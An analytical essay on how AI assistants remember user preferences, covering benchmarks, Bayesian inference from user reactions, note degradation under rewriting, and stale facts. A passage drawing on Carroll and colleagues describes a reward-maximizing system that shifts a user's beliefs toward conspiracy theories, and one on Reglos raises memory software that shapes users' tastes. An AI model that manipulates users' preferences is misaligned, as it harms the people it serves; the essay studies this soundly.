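Suppose the programmer needs 15 seconds to write "one line, please, and leave out the list of files", and a minute to read a bad answer, complain and wait for a new one. Memory then saves her time only if it fails in fewer than a quarter of cases. OpenAI's 2026 system failed on 28.7% of the preference prompts, so relying on memory would lose her about 17 seconds per request on average, slightly more than it takes to state the preference. For facts, the failure rate was 17.2%, so she would lose about 10 seconds, less than the 15 it would take to state the fact.

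The times are invented, and OpenAI may have chosen harder prompts than people usually send, so these results aren't a reason to switch memory off. But a rise from 71% to 90% could help a user more than the earlier rise from 31% to 71%, because she gets little from the improvement until the rate passes the break-even point and she can stop repeating herself. This may also explain the annoyance of the subscriber on OpenAI's forum, who previously had a smaller record but could rely on it.

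A full account would also include the time the user spends reviewing notes and removing preferences that the assistant applied where they didn't belong. The scores from OpenAI, AMemGym and QUMem don't measure this. Cheng and colleagues could count the messages their simulated users send, but simulated users don't get tired or work under time pressure.

### A trial with real users

The best way to settle the question would be to randomly assign people to use the same assistant with memory on or off, and follow them for several months. Randomization matters because people otherwise choose whether to use memory. Those who leave it on may have more repetitive work or like the assistant more, so comparing them with people who turn it off would mix these differences with the effect of memory.

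The researchers would have to assign each person, rather than each session, to work with or without memory. Someone who knows that her assistant remembers her will write shorter requests, so an unexpected session without memory would look worse than it would for someone used to explaining herself. The study would also have to last more than a few days, because memory helps little at first, and stale notes and mistaken rules take time to build up. The researchers could compare the groups month by month to see whether the benefit grows, levels off or declines.

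In a third group, each person should write a short document of their preferences and paste it in. If this group does as well as the group with automatic memory, most of the value comes from stating the preferences, and the more elaborate systems add little.

Each of the four claims would need its own measure. The researchers could test recall with questions and application with ordinary requests, some of which should be unrelated to the stored preferences. They could measure effort by the total time people spend on a task, including corrections and the upkeep of notes. To assess quality, they would need judges who don't know which group produced the work. At least some of the judges should be people, because GPT-5.2, when judging answers to users' own questions, favoured answers written with memories far more often than the users did.

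The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose people finish 60% of their tasks successfully without memory and 65% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40 + 0.65\times0.35)}{(0.65-0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

tasks, if every task were independent of the others. Tasks from the same person resemble each other, so the real number is higher. With 20 tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises by a factor of 2.9, to about 213 people in each group. Allowing for people who drop out, three groups might need 800 volunteers.

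OpenAI could run such a trial within its own product, which has hundreds of millions of users, but its announcement of the 2026 system doesn't report one. Cheng and colleagues used simulated users, and the PersonaMem histories that Wang and colleagues used were also generated automatically. The 87 people who chose between answers to their own past questions did compare memory with no memory, but they judged single answers. They didn't use the assistant for months, correct its mistakes, or do without what it had learned about them.

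## Whether a user's reactions show what the user wants

In tests such as AMemGym, the researchers know what each simulated user wants because they decided it in advance. A deployed assistant has to infer it from what the user says and does. The programmer who cut her commit message to one line may want brevity everywhere, in commit messages only, or just this once. Or she may have cut the other two paragraphs because she thought they were wrong.

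Bayes' rule gives the standard way to weigh these explanations:

$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{reaction}, \text{draft}) \propto P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{preference}, \text{draft})\; P(\text{preference} \mid \text{draft}).$$

A reaction is informative only if people with different preferences would react differently to the same draft. Some reactions separate the explanations much better than others:

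| Reaction | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Commit messages: one line." | Exceptions she hasn't thought of |
| Correction | "That's too long." | What length she wants, and for which texts |
| Edit | She cuts three paragraphs to one line | Why she cut them, and whether she is now satisfied |
| Silence | She uses the message unchanged | Whether she liked it, tolerated it or didn't read it |

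Users complain more often than they praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In the later turns, more than half the messages contained feedback, mostly negative, such as a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

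An assistant also has to notice feedback to learn from it. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for feedback in these conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. Current models probably do better. But *Reglos* (2026), which describes a personal memory agent, cites evidence that even frontier models often miss preferences that users only imply.

An assistant that notices a user's correction can usually use it to improve its answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A much smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it. A language model graded the revisions, and its grades on the real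 conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

These results concern fixing one answer, which is easier than learning a lasting preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of what they found. They excluded cases like the user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Those cases are the important ones for an assistant's notes, but the pasta user's remark doesn't show whether the user is vegan or has a vegan guest coming to dinner.

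### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed learning preferences from the changes people make to an assistant's drafts. Users make these edits anyway, because they need the text. The researchers called their framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. In each round, CIPHER works as follows:

1. The user supplies a document. CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents (one or five of them) and the preference it inferred for each.
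2. A language model combines these preferences into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft. The edit cost is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version.
4. If the cost is above a threshold, the model infers a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

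GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. It edited a draft only if the draft didn't satisfy that preference. These were the total edit costs:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
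|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. But less editing didn't mean that CIPHER had inferred the right preference. Gao and colleagues also checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the user's preferences for other types of document. The version of CIPHER that needed the least editing for emails passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing. Results varied a lot between runs, so the fact that the two versions ranked in opposite order on the two measures could be due to chance.

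*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in learning from edits. A user who edits only unacceptable drafts leaves a draft that meets 65% of her preferences unchanged, just as she would one that meets them all. The draft also influences what she writes, so her final version partly reflects the assistant's choices.

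An alternative method, called PROSE, has the user and the assistant write separately from the same material. It compares the two texts, revises its description of the user's preferences and writes again, until the description stops changing or the method reaches a limit. It then drops any part of the description that the user's other writing doesn't support. PROSE outperformed CIPHER by 33%, again with a simulated user. Few people would write an email just to train an assistant, but many have years of emails from before they used one, which the assistant could learn from.

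Even a heavily edited text may not be what the user wanted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a user may improve a draft only partly, so the edited version shows what she prefers to the draft and not necessarily what she would like best. They study how to train a model's weights, but the same caution applies to notes about a user's preferences. If a user cuts three paragraphs to one line, "preferred one line to three paragraphs" is a safer record than "wants one line".

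### Real people edit less consistently

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of these methods on people. They first ran a simulation in which GPT-4o edited summaries for a given audience, such as children watching television. After one edited example, the two learning methods did better than the version without learning.

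Gröner and Chiou then gave a similar task to people, each of whom worked through ten summaries with one of the methods. Only one of the two learning methods produced a significant improvement, but everyone who used it had mostly just cut sentences, which they took as a sign of fatigue. They concluded that neither learning method had clearly helped.

GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while the participants' averaged 88. GPT-4o's style was also more extreme and more consistent than theirs, which makes preferences easier to infer. Gains measured with simulated users, including those Gao and colleagues report for CIPHER, may therefore overstate what an assistant would learn from a real person.

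Of the 64 people who finished the experiment, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for working too fast and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, so only 30 remained. They assumed those 16 weren't taking the task seriously, though some may have thought the summary was good enough. An assistant faces the same ambiguity whenever a user accepts a draft without comment.

### What ten acceptances show

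Suppose an assistant has begun to write short replies, and the user accepts ten in a row. The assistant's record-keeper, the model that updates its notes, starts by assigning equal probability to two possibilities, that she prefers short replies or that she doesn't care about length. A user who prefers short replies accepts 95% of them, and an indifferent user accepts 90%, because most short replies are good enough.

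Each acceptance multiplies the odds that she prefers short replies by 0.95/0.90. After ten acceptances,

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{10} \approx 1.7,$$

which raises the probability from 50% to 63%. Put another way, out of 100 users who prefer short replies, about 60 would accept all ten. So would about 35 out of 100 indifferent users. Someone who has accepted all ten could easily belong to either group.

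Now suppose the record-keeper wrongly assumes that an indifferent user accepts a short reply only half the time. The same ten acceptances then give

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 613,$$

and the record-keeper becomes 99.8% sure that she prefers short replies. The user has behaved in exactly the same way. The error comes entirely from underestimating how readily people accept things they have no opinion about.

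After a user accepts several short replies, a language model might write "user prefers short replies". It makes a mistake if it treats each acceptance as approval of whatever was distinctive about the reply, in this case its length. The user may have accepted the replies because they were correct.

More acceptances won't help much, because the assistant now writes only short replies and never sees how the user would react to a long one, so its own replies bias the evidence it learns from.

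Statisticians call the ratio in these calculations a Bayes factor. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) uses the same idea to choose which past messages to retrieve, because a message that resembles the current request may reveal little about what the user wants now.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation above treats each acceptance as new evidence, but a record-keeper can also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a user once asks for a shorter reply, and the assistant saves a note. In the next session, the software loads the note, and the assistant mentions that she prefers short replies. If the record-keeper later reads that transcript and saves the remark as a new observation, the record will contain two notes based on one request.

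If the original request multiplied the odds by 3, it would raise an even chance to 75%. Counting the request five times would multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$ and raise the probability to 99.6%. CIPHER has a related problem. Whenever the user leaves a draft mostly unchanged, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used as the preference for that document. A mistaken but tolerable preference could therefore end up in all five examples CIPHER retrieves for the next draft.

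OpenClaw guards against counting the same fact twice. When its software loads notes or search results into a session, it marks that text as recalled. Before the nightly review looks for new memories in the transcripts, OpenClaw removes the marked passages, so a fact that the assistant recalls a hundred times still counts only once. The designers say audits of always-on assistants have found that most automatically saved memories were noise, including recalled notes that the software had saved again.

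This should stop direct copying, but it can't remove the note's effect on the assistant's behaviour. If a note leads the assistant to write a one-line commit message and the programmer accepts it, the diary entry "wrote one line, user accepted" can get through because it contains no recalled text. A paraphrase such as "I've kept this brief, as you like" might also get through. Recalling a fact also helps a diary line qualify for promotion, even though it doesn't create another copy.

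Keeping the source of every note would help. Wang and colleagues' QUMem links each memory to the messages that support it. A record-keeper could use such links to count each of the user's requests once, even if a request produced several notes. The record-keeper could also record which note was in use when the user accepted something, and give that acceptance little weight.

### Whose preference it is, and where it applies

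Even independent evidence can be about someone other than the user. The Hindustan Times article on chatbot memory describes a parent who asks about ADHD symptoms in a child. Weeks later, when the parent asks for productivity advice, the chatbot may adapt it to attention difficulties that the parent doesn't have. On a shared account, one person's work on a résumé can lead the chatbot to offer job-search advice to someone else.

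The article also reports a hypothetical example from Google, in which an assistant sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that he loves golf, when he was only there for his son. If a golf enthusiast and a golfer's father would take about the same number of photos, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and the large number is little evidence of the user's tastes. One photo of the son playing while his father reads a newspaper would be more useful.

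Recording where a memory came from doesn't solve this. OpenClaw labels text the user typed as coming from the owner, and the parent did type the question about ADHD. The record would also need to include who the question was about. When the conversation doesn't make that clear, the assistant could save "asked about ADHD symptoms" and leave out any conclusion about the parent.

A preference can also be correct but apply only in some settings. Wang and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says in one conversation that she likes concise code and that her current project must work with Python 3.9. The first may hold for years, while the second applies only to this project. If the assistant stores both in one note, it has to retrieve them together.

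The test of CIPHER shows that applying a preference outside its setting can give the user more to edit. Summaries from a method that learned one preference for all documents needed about 20% more editing than summaries from a method that learned nothing. The simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, but had more to fix when the method used them for a children's story.

OpenClaw attaches a project label to notes it writes while working in a code repository. When the user works in another repository, those notes rank slightly lower in searches, and their trigger phrases don't bring them up automatically. But OpenClaw never applies project labels to `USER.md`, where it keeps standing preferences. If it records the programmer's preference for short commit messages there as "Prefer brief writing", that preference will apply in every project.

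### When the assistant changes the preference

A user's preferences may change because of what the assistant does. For example, an assistant might record that a programmer "prefers one-line messages" when she is in fact indifferent to long commit messages. After six months of reading the assistant's one-liners, she may come to find long messages tiresome. The record would then be true, though it was false when the assistant wrote it.

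Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this mathematically. In a standard model of decision-making, a system chooses actions to maximize its total reward, and the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. The system then needs a rule for whose judgement counts. Two of the options are

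$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$. Under the first rule, the person judges each step by the preferences they have at the time, while under the second, every step is judged by the preferences they started with.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that follows the first rule will convert him. A system that follows the second rule won't convert Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, even if he would later have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this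 lock-in.

They compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want, while others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. One of the cautious rules allows only actions that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system at all. In Bob's case, the system could never show him a conspiracy theory under that rule.

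The part of this analysis about incentives applies only weakly to notes, because writing a note doesn't train the model to make its user easier to please. A developer could create such an incentive, though, by automatically revising the software that writes and uses notes. *Reglos* describes a system that revises this software and keeps the changes that pass a fixed evaluation. If the evaluation measured how satisfied users were months later, the process might favour changes that shaped their tastes.

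Lock-in carries over more directly, because it can happen without an incentive. An assistant that relies in June on a note from January applies the preferences the user had in January. Carroll and colleagues add that asking the person again may not help, since someone whose preferences have been locked in may confirm them. For example, the programmer who now finds long messages tiresome would approve the note if she reviewed it.

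### What recommender systems suggest

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) calls the echo chambers created by recommender systems the closest analogy to lock-in between people and language models. A recommender shows a user a few videos, records which ones she watches and selects more like them. As with an assistant's notes, what the recommender shows her limits what it can learn.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* is mainly about groups, because models learn from the preferences of many people already influenced by earlier models. An assistant's notes affect one user and leave the model unchanged, so in this respect they are more like a personal video feed. Joseph, the Harvard researcher who keeps memory off, also compares chatbot memory to a social-media feed, where lingering on a few posts can change everything that follows.

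The analogy with feeds is also weaker because a feed chooses what the person sees, whereas an assistant's user usually starts with her own request and can ask for something different. This should limit narrowing in the subjects she discusses, but it gives less protection against narrowing in things she rarely specifies, such as the length of an answer, the tools the assistant recommends or the options it leaves out.

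Many recommenders also optimize for clicks or other measures of engagement. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods. A note-keeper that counts acceptances without ever checking whether the accepted answers proved useful also relies only on immediate reactions, though it isn't maximizing clicks.

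Even for recommenders, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes the link between personalized recommendations and political polarization as a hypothesis. The analogy with recommenders is a reason to look for narrowing in assistants, but it doesn't establish how much narrowing occurs.

### Can corrections break the loop?

Users often correct their assistants, and the results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that corrections help. This works well when an error is visible, such as a reply that is too long. It works badly when a reply is acceptable but another would have been better, because the user has nothing to object to. Users can also correct the assistant's notes directly, but they have to look at them first, and many never check their memory settings, according to the Hindustan Times article.

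The assistant could also ask a question such as "Do you want this for commit messages only, or for everything you write?" The user can usually answer in a few seconds, and a well-chosen question can settle a point that dozens of acceptances leave unclear. But frequent questions are disruptive, and people don't always know what they prefer until they see it. Asking also can't reveal whether a preference came from the assistant, because the user would sincerely report the preference she has now.

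The assistant can also occasionally offer an alternative. Suppose a user who prefers short replies accepts a long one only 40% of the time, while an indifferent user accepts it 90% of the time. If a user rejects the long reply, the odds that she prefers short ones rise by a factor of 0.60/0.10 = 6, about as much as they would after 33 accepted short replies. If she accepts it, the odds fall by more than half. Either reaction is far more informative than another accepted short reply.

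Misra and colleagues use a method of this kind to choose among several trained versions of a model. In each round $t$, it picks the version $i$ with the lowest value of

$$\bar{c}_i - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar{c}_i$ is the average editing that version has needed so far, $N_i$ is how often the method has used it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the method explores. A version that the method has rarely used gets a large deduction, so it occasionally gets another try. An assistant could choose between long and short replies in the same way. If the user never edits either, both have a cost of zero, and the assistant has no reason to record a preference.

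The drawback is that some of the alternatives will be worse, and the user has to read them. Showing two short versions side by side can make this less annoying. An assistant should experiment with the length of a summary but not with a food allergy. It can only offer alternatives that it thinks of. Offering them can correct a false note about a stable preference and may keep the user familiar with other styles, but it can't restore the preference the user would have had without the assistant.

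### An experiment on narrowing

Measuring narrowing is difficult because an assistant that has correctly learned a preference will also offer less variety. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting people who have no strong preference about a harmless matter of style, such as whether answers have headings. To find them, researchers could ask volunteers to choose between pairs of texts that are identical except that one has headings.

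With the participants' consent, the researchers would then add either "prefers headings" or "prefers plain paragraphs", chosen at random, to each person's memory file. A third group would use the assistant with memory off. Everyone would do their ordinary work for several months while the assistant updated its notes as usual. Participants would know that the study might alter their notes, but not which ones.

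The researchers would measure three things. They would check whether the planted notes survived. Each month, they would give the same requests to a copy of every participant's assistant and count how many answers had headings. Finally, they would repeat the original choices, using texts from another source, and calculate

$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses headings} \mid \text{headings note}) - P(\text{chooses headings} \mid \text{plain note}).$$

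$\Delta$ should start close to zero. If the planted notes disappear and the assistants' answers become similar again, ordinary corrections are enough to break the loop. If the notes survive while $\Delta$ stays near zero, the assistants are acting on false preferences that their users tolerate. If $\Delta$ rises, the assistants have changed what people want, and the group without memory would show how preferences develop without notes.

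A fourth group could get a planted note and an assistant that occasionally offers the other style. If false notes disappear sooner in this group, the researchers could compare that benefit with the time people spent on drafts they didn't want. The participants would have to be real people, because a simulated user that edits as consistently as GPT-4o did would probably correct the notes too quickly.

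## Whether repeated rewriting keeps the record accurate

A note that was true when the assistant saved it can become false because the user's life changes or a model rewords it. Both become more likely with time. An assistant with a year of records about someone may therefore have a less accurate picture of her than one with a month of records.

### Too long or too condensed

The simplest way to avoid damaging a record is never to rewrite it, but then it keeps growing. A programmer who adds one line to `CLAUDE.md` every working day will have 200 lines after 40 weeks. Anthropic advises keeping the file shorter than that, because a longer one takes up more of the context window and Claude follows it less reliably, but Claude Code will still load a file of up to 4 MiB in full. A long file is also more likely to contain contradictory rules, and Claude may choose between them arbitrarily.

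Users can put off the problem by attaching a rule to certain files, so that it loads only when Claude works on them. Claude Code's `/doctor` command also proposes shortening instruction files by removing facts that Claude can work out from the code and keeping warnings, reasons and unusual conventions. That is a safe way to shorten notes about software, but Claude can't work out from code that a user wants bad news first. If a rewrite drops that preference, the assistant can recover it only from the user or from an old conversation.

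### From 18,282 tokens to 122

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes lost more than 99% of their length in one rewrite. The agent was working through AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email. It used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites the notes as it works through the tasks. After 60 steps the notes contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

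This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often notes collapse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also describe a slower loss called brevity bias, in which models that repeatedly improve a set of instructions tend to end up with short, general ones. A note such as "one-line commit messages, except for database changes" might shrink to "prefers brief writing" in the same way.

Their alternative, ACE, stores notes as separate entries and divides the work among three roles:

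1. The generator attempts the task and reports which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. The curator turns those lessons into a few new entries.

Ordinary software then adds the entries to the notes, without a language model. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. The software updates the counts and removes near-duplicates, but it doesn't rephrase the rest of the notes, so a mistake in one update can't erase everything.

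The agent's average score on AppWorld was 42.4% without notes, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, and 56.1% with ACE. When ACE could also use training examples to prepare its notes, the score reached 59.5%. The notes were long, and the agent read more than twice as much text per task as it did without them. So ACE preserves detail partly by keeping long notes, which Anthropic warns about.

AppWorld also provides good feedback, because code either runs or fails. On a test of labelling figures in financial reports, where ACE had no correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. An assistant learning a user's preferences often lacks clear feedback too. If the user accepts a summary without comment, a generator has little basis for deciding which notes helped.

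### Notes that help at first

Repeated updates can make a record worse, even when each update is careful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions together, it solved every puzzle.

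When a test uses puzzles that a model has already solved, some decline in accuracy is likely by chance. But in a larger test, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updating. The solutions were correct throughout, so the drop came from how the model condensed them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then gave newer models full control of their notes, including the power to inspect, revise and delete them:

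| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, though Claude still did better at the end than it had without notes. If the test had stopped at each model's best score, notes would have appeared to help all of them.

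The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. ACE was among them, so keeping separate entries reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Length doesn't seem to explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. This result is consistent with Anthropic's advice, because solving a puzzle with irrelevant text in the prompt is different from following 400 instructions at once.

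To find out which part of an update does the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no condensed notes | 76.6% |

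Removing only the model's ability to rewrite notes raised accuracy by 20.8 points. When a model could only add notes, hiding the old ones from it raised accuracy by 20 points, apparently because mistakes in the old notes had been influencing the new ones. Deleting entries also helped. These results favour systems that keep or remove whole entries, as OpenClaw mostly does, over systems in which a model rewrites the entire file.

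Raw records did best here, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that nobody can keep adding them to the context window forever. In AMemGym, which tests memory of a user's circumstances, selected notes did better than the whole conversation. Rewriting may also damage lessons about puzzles more than it damages preferences, because a small change in wording can make a procedure useless, while "prefers short replies" keeps its meaning through most rephrasing.

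### How a rule loses its exceptions

Exceptions and conditions are easier to lose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a model dropped the circumstances in which its lessons applied as it condensed them. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere began to interfere with tasks in which the model had to clean the object first.

The programmer's rule about tests could go wrong in the same way. It began as "Run the tests for the changed code first, then all tests before committing." To save space, a model might shorten this to "Run only the tests for the changed code." The new line is clear and resembles what she once said, so she could easily approve it in a review. The next rewrite would then start from the shorter line, which gives no sign that anything is missing.

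Mixing different kinds of work in one set of notes made overgeneralization worse. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, one approach kept a single set of notes covering all the tasks so far, while another wrote fresh notes for each task. Overgeneralized entries, as judged by a language model, accumulated about five times as fast in the combined notes. A user who keeps separate notes for cooking and programming may therefore lose fewer of the exceptions in each.

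Another remedy is to show the assistant the user's original words. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that searches condensed versions of facts but gives the model the original sentence when it answers. The original takes up more room but keeps any exceptions the user stated. When the facts were detailed, the model's answers were less accurate with only the condensed form, and restoring the original sentence recovered the accuracy.

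### Old and new notes side by side

If the assistant adds a new preference without removing the old one, a later search may find both. Murshed (2026) measured the effect in *StaleBench* with 468 public facts that had changed, such as a cyclist's team. The search put the current fact first in about 99% of cases, whether or not older versions also appeared among the five results the model received.

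| Model answering | Current version only | Old versions as well | Old versions as well, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Both models often chose an old answer from further down the list, even when the right one was at the top. Adding the year to each statement solved most of the problem. These are only two models, and newer ones might make this mistake less often without dates. Still, a date adds only a few tokens, and this result is a good reason to prefer OpenClaw's dated preferences to the undated ones that its overview recommends.

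The newest note is a less reliable guide to a user's preferences than to a cyclist's team. A rider who joins a new team leaves the old one, but a programmer can want detailed explanations in a project she is learning and concise ones in a project she knows well. An assistant that always follows the newest note would get one of the projects wrong. It has to determine whether the new note replaces the old one or applies to a different situation, and it can't tell that from the date.

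### When a true note goes stale

In OpenAI's example, the note about a July trip to Singapore contains the date needed to correct it. Once July is over, ChatGPT can put the note in the past tense without hearing from the user, and the revised note will usually be right.

The Hindustan Times article on chatbot memory gives a harder example. A user says she is training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it. Six months later, the assistant is still planning meals and exercise for a very active person. Its note about her training has no end date. Even if the note included the race date, rewriting it after that date would produce "You ran a marathon in October", which is also false. The assistant can't learn about the injury by reprocessing conversations that don't mention it.

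Some changes fall between these cases because the user implies them without stating them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop recommending the bike for now.

| Example | What the assistant has to go on | What could correct the note |
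|---|---|---|
| Trip to Singapore | A date that has passed | Rewriting by date |
| Cyclist with a broken leg | A later remark that implies the change | Comparing new remarks with old notes |
| Marathon runner with a torn ligament | Nothing | Asking the user |

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios with the help of language models, had experts check them, and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones. They then asked three kinds of question. The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall:

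| Question | The new remark concerns the same fact | The new remark affects the fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| The user cycles every day, so what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% | 14% |
| How should the user travel to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but mostly treated it as current when a request assumed it was. Newer models may do better. The low scores on requests that assume an outdated fact are still a concern, because an assistant can make the same assumption itself when it loads an old note.

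Separate memory systems mostly did worse, though they ran on a much smaller model. LightMem, the best of the existing systems, retrieved the relevant old note for 60.5% of new remarks, but flagged only 3.3% of those retrieved notes as needing an update. Even with the old note retrieved, it rarely identified that the new remark affected it.

Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype that checks its old notes, including those on related subjects, whenever it learns something new. It can keep a note, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current situation is unknown. This raised the same small model's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. But the prototype gave suitable advice on requests like the one about travelling to work in only 32% of direct cases and 43% of indirect ones, and Gemini still did better on those.

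A system that looks for implied changes can also infer ones that haven't happened. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the system is expected to conclude that the user has moved. A holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. In a case like this, it is better to record the user's current home as "unknown" than to enter a new address.

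For the marathon runner, the assistant has to ask. It can choose when by estimating how long notes of that kind usually stay true. If half of them are out of date after $h$ months, the chance that a note is still true after $t$ months is roughly

$$P(\text{still true}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Suppose $h$ is four months for a training plan and 50 years for a food allergy. After six months, the training note has a 35% chance of being true and the allergy note a 99% chance. The assistant should ask "Are you still training?" before it plans a week of runs, but it needn't keep asking about the allergy. If $h$ were the same for every note, the assistant would give both notes the same chance of being true.

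### Replacing one entry at a time

Replacing an old entry with a new one keeps the file short and removes the contradiction. The new text comes from what the user has just said, whereas in the puzzle tests, where rewriting did so much harm, the model rewrote lessons from its own earlier summaries.

The software must first identify which entries concern the same thing. One method gives each fact a label, or key, such as "route to work", and allows one current value per key. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compared a store that used keys with one that ignored them. None of the 1,200 prompts from the store with keys contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% of those from the other. The test deliberately changed 80% of its facts, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. The keyed store's remaining errors came from confusing people with the same name.

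Matching a new statement to the one it replaces is harder when people speak naturally. Murshed tested a method that looked for a person's full name in each statement. Searches using it found the current fact 97.2% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Preferences have no names to match, so "Keep it short" might replace the rule about commit messages or apply only to the email the user is writing.

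A model can destroy a correct note by wrongly matching a new fact to it. Murshed also tested a method that has a model edit or delete nearby facts whenever a new one arrives. With the larger model, the method supported correct answers in 98% of cases. The smaller model deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and searches no longer found any version of 13.3% of the facts.

A safer option is to mark the old entry as replaced and keep the assistant from using it. The mark only helps if the software checks it. Graphiti, a memory system that labels outdated facts, did not use those labels in its default search. Putting the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

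### What a 25% limit allows

OpenClaw already has several of these protections. It keeps existing entries word for word unless the model decides to merge or replace them. Its references to the diary can help someone find a lost exception, and the earlier version it stores lets them undo a bad overnight update, but only after someone notices the error.

The software can catch one kind of error by itself. By default, OpenClaw rejects a rewrite that removes more than 25% of the entries in the current file. This would have stopped a collapse like the one in AppWorld, if the notes had consisted of separate entries. But the limit starts again with each rewrite. If every rewrite removes as much as it can and nothing new comes in, the share of the original entries left after ten is

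$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056,$$

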